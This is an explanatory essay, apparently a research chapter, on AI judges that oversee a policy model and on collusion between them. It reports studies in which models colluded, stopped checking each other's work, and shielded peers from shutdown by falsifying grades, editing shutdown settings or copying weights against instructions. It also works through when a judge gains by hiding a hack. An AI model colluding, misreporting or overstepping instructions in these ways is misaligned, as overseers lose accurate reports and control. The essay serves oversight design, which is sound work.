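That correction fails when the stronger judge's errors are concentrated on one kind of hack. If the stronger judge always accepts that hack as honest, a first judge that is 90% sure it has found the hack receives a penalty of 0.81 for reporting 0.9 and no penalty for reporting 0. The first judge therefore learns to ignore a hack it could already recognise, and the policy learns to leave the same hack out of its confessions. All the stated probabilities then look accurate, because each model correctly predicts what the others will report.

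Millidge acknowledges that these scores calibrate the models to each other and cannot prevent a failure they share. He would give the stronger judge more compute, the archive of past hacks and the option of asking a person. Those advantages should reduce its errors, but they do not guarantee that it will catch what the first judge missed, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

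Rewarding judges for accurate verdicts requires some cases where an outside source has established the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues' judges learned from known answers, and the forecasting models learned from real events. A developer could reward judges only on planted tasks, cases that can be checked exactly and cases that experts have labelled, and use disagreements on other cases to choose which ones a person should examine.

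Outside checks are also imperfect, because human auditors miss some hacks. If auditors who never miss a hack check 150 cases and find none, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the unaudited cases contain one. If the auditors catch only half of the hacks they examine, that upper bound rises to about 4%. If they always miss a particular kind of hack, the audits can't put an upper bound on how common it is.

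## When models cooperate instead of checking each other

The judges discussed so far let hacks through by mistake. A judge could also recognise a hack and not report it because it gains something from the policy's success. This is collusion, in which models meant to check each other cooperate against the overseer. Adding judges does not help if the new ones also collude.

### Three reasons for a judge's silence

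A judge may pass a bad output because it shares the policy's mistake and misses the fault, because it favours outputs that resemble its own, or because it is pursuing a goal it shares with the policy. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the verdict alone doesn't show which one applies. A developer can investigate by planting a known fault and checking whether the verdict changes with the circumstances.

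| Where the judge meets the fault | Shared mistake | Favouritism | Joint aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an unrelated model's work | Misses it | Reports it | Reports it |
| In the policy's work | Misses it | Misses it | Stays silent |
| In the policy's work, when silence can bring no return | Misses it | Misses it | Reports it |

For the last row, the developer might tell the judge that the policy has been retired. Real results would be reporting rates, which would be less clear-cut than the results shown here. A judge that recognised the test could also stay silent in all three rows, which would look like a shared mistake.

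*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how models favour their own actions by having them rate the same action in different contexts. Ten models rated code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to their own work. In a new conversation, their ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a ranking score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. The score fell to 0.92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action.

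Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias. The bias came from the action's position in the conversation, and it was much weaker for work by other models or people. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of examples would therefore miss most of it. No partner stood to gain. Khullar and colleagues think the bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, but both falsely reassure the overseer.

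### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

The technologist Eric Drexler has argued for years that developers can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they do not trust, even systems far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he writes that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many different systems, especially if a single defector can expose the rest.

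Developers have much control over whether models cooperate instead of checking each other. They can use different models to propose answers, criticise them and oversee the work, and give the critics the objective of finding faults. They can also give each model only the information its task requires. If a model's weights stay fixed and it keeps no memory between tasks, it has no later chance to return a favour. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

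Copies of one model are an obvious problem because they may all make the same choice without communicating. Drexler proposes treating copies as a single source of information and giving the roles that check each other to different models. He also stresses that he is claiming only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute his claim.

### Yudkowsky's case that it is not

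Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason reliably about each other's code. In his example, one system secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and produces designs for tiny machines. Another, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and it doesn't need to know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

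Yudkowsky says that this kind of verification is beyond systems of human-level intelligence, so the example is not a prediction about current judges. In another version he gives, which involves no reasoning about commitments, the designer hides the code for a new AI in the design, and a sufficiently capable checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. This version is harder for Drexler's scheme to handle because the judge has to read the policy's output, which can carry an offer even if the developer cuts every other channel between the two models.

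AI systems with different goals can still make a deal, even though one reply to Yudkowsky is that such systems are rivals and will turn on each other. Suppose that two systems will both be shut down unless they cooperate, and that cooperating gives each an even chance of ending up in control. If control is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, cooperating is worth 0.5 to each system and shutdown is worth 0. The gain disappears only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that one system's victory is worth −1 to the other. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train such a pair with current methods. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* treats code inspection and unusual decision theories as plausible but unnecessary for an alliance. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a related worry, that AI systems might keep each other in check but still act towards people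 like an unchecked government.

Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not just claims about what "smart entities" would do. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof, and grants that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. They disagree about whether such systems could do enough to make the world safe before stronger ones arrive. An intermediate view is that large, carefully designed ensembles can resist collusion but a single pair of models, as in debate, eventually cannot.

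### When does silence pay?

The shutdown example leaves out something a developer can offer, which is a reward for the system that reports. Suppose that a policy hacks in every round and that a judge notices. A confirmed report earns the judge a bonus of 3, after which the policy stops hacking and there is nothing more to earn. Silence earns the judge 1 per round, perhaps because the developer trains both models on a shared reward for accepted work. After each round there is a probability δ that the two will meet again. Staying silent for good is then worth

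1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

If the policy and the judge meet only once, silence is worth 1 and the judge does better to report. Silence becomes the better choice once δ exceeds two-thirds, which means more than three expected rounds in total. At δ = 0.9, silence is worth 10. Cooperation breaks down if the final round is known in advance, at least for models that can think ahead. The judge would report in that round, so the policy would not hack in it. The round before then becomes effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

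Now suppose that an audit uncovers the hack with probability a in each round, before the judge collects its gain. The arrangement ends and the judge pays a fine F:

value of silence = ( (1 − a) − aF ) / ( 1 − δ(1 − a) )

The table gives this value at δ = 0.9. The judge should report whenever it is below 3.

| Chance that an audit uncovers the hack | No fine | Fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
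| 5% | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 | −4.3 |

Without a fine, audits have to uncover about 19% of hacks to remove a judge's incentive to stay silent. With a fine of 10, just over 5% is enough. This assumes that a judge that comes forward is not fined for its earlier silence. Competition law works similarly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes leniency programmes that typically give the first cartel member to confess full immunity or a much smaller fine.

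A single honest judge has the same effect as an audit of every output. Even if it notices only a fifth of the hacks, each of the other judges does better to report first, as long as the honest judge notices some of the hacks that the others are hiding.

Using more judges can help even when none of them is honest. Suppose that each judge reports the hack by chance in 5% of rounds. If a judge has five partners who do so independently, at least one of them reports the hack in about 23% of rounds, and the judge no longer gains by staying silent. If the five partners are copies that always report together, they still expose the hack in only 5% of rounds.

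With this bonus, the judge would earn 3 every round if the policy kept hacking after each report, so it would benefit from the hacks continuing. It would also gain from false accusations whenever the confirmation was unreliable. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes deposits to address this. An agent that reports collusion puts down a deposit and loses it if the report is invalid. If the report is valid, the accused agents lose theirs. The accused could all stop colluding temporarily to make a true report look false, so the scheme relies on further collateral within the group to discourage that.

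### Agents that stopped checking each other

The calculation assumes a judge that responds to what it stands to gain. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that current models often don't. In the experiments, two agents each look for bugs in a Python function and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject. But each agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and accepting usually earns those points.

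Pairs of agents that never received a reward never both accepted. Once a rewarded pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it under different conditions, with 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
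| Unexplained penalty of 10 for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty as large as the reward made no significant difference by itself. Explaining it worked well on one model only.

Replacing one of the agents did not solve the problem either. When rewards had stopped, the replacement always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When rewards continued, the replacement learned to accept too. Even when the replacement came from a different model family, both agents were accepting again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents started fresh. This suggests that using different models, the easiest of Drexler's conditions to meet, is not enough on its own.

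It is less clear whether these agents shared an aim. Cahyono describes what they had learned as a belief that a summary is enough evidence, and one further test supports this. When the agents could send complete logs and one agent's work was deliberately faulty, its partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents had stopped checking but were not covering for each other. A fault would still get through if a summary omitted it. The study used only one kind of task, and its rates may be higher than usual because it selected pairs that had broken the rule within ten rounds.

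In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that favour each other at their team's expense. The agents had to share out work such as software repairs or hospital transfers, and two of them had a private channel. Without being told to favour each other, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence, because 11 or more models would show a gain about a third of the time even if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 models showed a gain, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

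The agents' messages did not always match their actions. Without the instruction, a judge's rating of how collusive the conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by a full point for only two models. Other agents planned to collude but then often made ordinary choices. Nakamura and colleagues also could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra way to communicate, which might help two agents coordinate for innocent reasons. Most of their teams were copies of one model.

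### Do models protect each other?

In some experiments, a model's honest report would get another model shut down. Potter and colleagues found in 2026 that models sometimes protect the other model, and *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports a replication with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one scenario, the model grades 20 answers by another AI agent that is bound to fail, knowing that a low score will get the agent removed. In other scenarios, the model can edit the shutdown settings, or copy the agent's weights to another server despite instructions to leave or delete them. Company records describe how well the two have worked together and give a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

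The models shielded the other agent in some runs, and in most scenarios they did so more often when the records described a good relationship. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification, so it was not simply overlooking the failure. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task openly, which at least keeps the overseer informed.

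The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore a poor explanation for the false reports, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better.

Testing for only one form of protection can mislead. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% over the later stages of training, but the rate of behaving honestly only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The combined rate for the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3% to 15.1%.

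The exact rates are unstable. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different figures when they ran that model again. More reasoning made protection more common in Gemini and less common in GPT-5.2. The scenarios are also artificial, since few real judges receive a numerical trust score for the model they are grading or learn that a bad grade will lead to its shutdown. The agents in the Hugging Face incident helped each other without permission, but they were working on the same tasks and none was assigned to judge the others.

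### What a judge and a policy can share

The easiest way to separate the judge from the policy is to give the judge a new conversation. This removes the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured and does not reduce accuracy, even if the judge and the policy have the same weights.

Using a judge with different weights is less attractive if it is worse at recognising hacks. Suppose a copy of the policy recognises 90% of hacks, while a different model recognises 80% and reports them all. The copy is still the better judge unless it fails to report more than one in nine of the hacks it recognises. A developer who can afford both can investigate whatever either one flags. The different model then also serves as the possible honest judge in the repeated game, where noticing a fifth of the hacks was enough.

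Giving the judge and the policy a shared training reward is harder to justify. If the judge gets more reward whenever the policy's work is accepted, the developer has given it a reason not to report faults. Singh and colleagues describe empty, easily judged programs, which show that models can cooperate in this way without plotting. Opposed rewards cause problems too, such as the trivial objections from Kenton and colleagues' critic. Rewarding the judge for verdicts that an outside check confirms avoids both problems, but only in cases that somebody can check.

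Some designs, such as debate and appeals, need the judge and the policy to exchange messages. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion. But restricting messages can backfire. Cahyono's agents began accepting unchecked work because the channel was too small to carry the required evidence. Enlarging the channel was the only remedy that worked immediately without erasing anything. A developer should therefore limit what the policy can say to the judge, but give the judge direct access to the files and logs it has to check.

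Clearing a judge's memory after each output involves a similar trade-off. It prevents the judge from continuing a bargain or a bad habit, but also from noticing a pattern across many outputs. The developer could give the judge a list of confirmed hacks in place of its old conversations. Deleting only part of the record is unreliable. Cahyono removed the agents' messages, private notes or reasons for past verdicts, one kind at a time, and mutual acceptance continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part.
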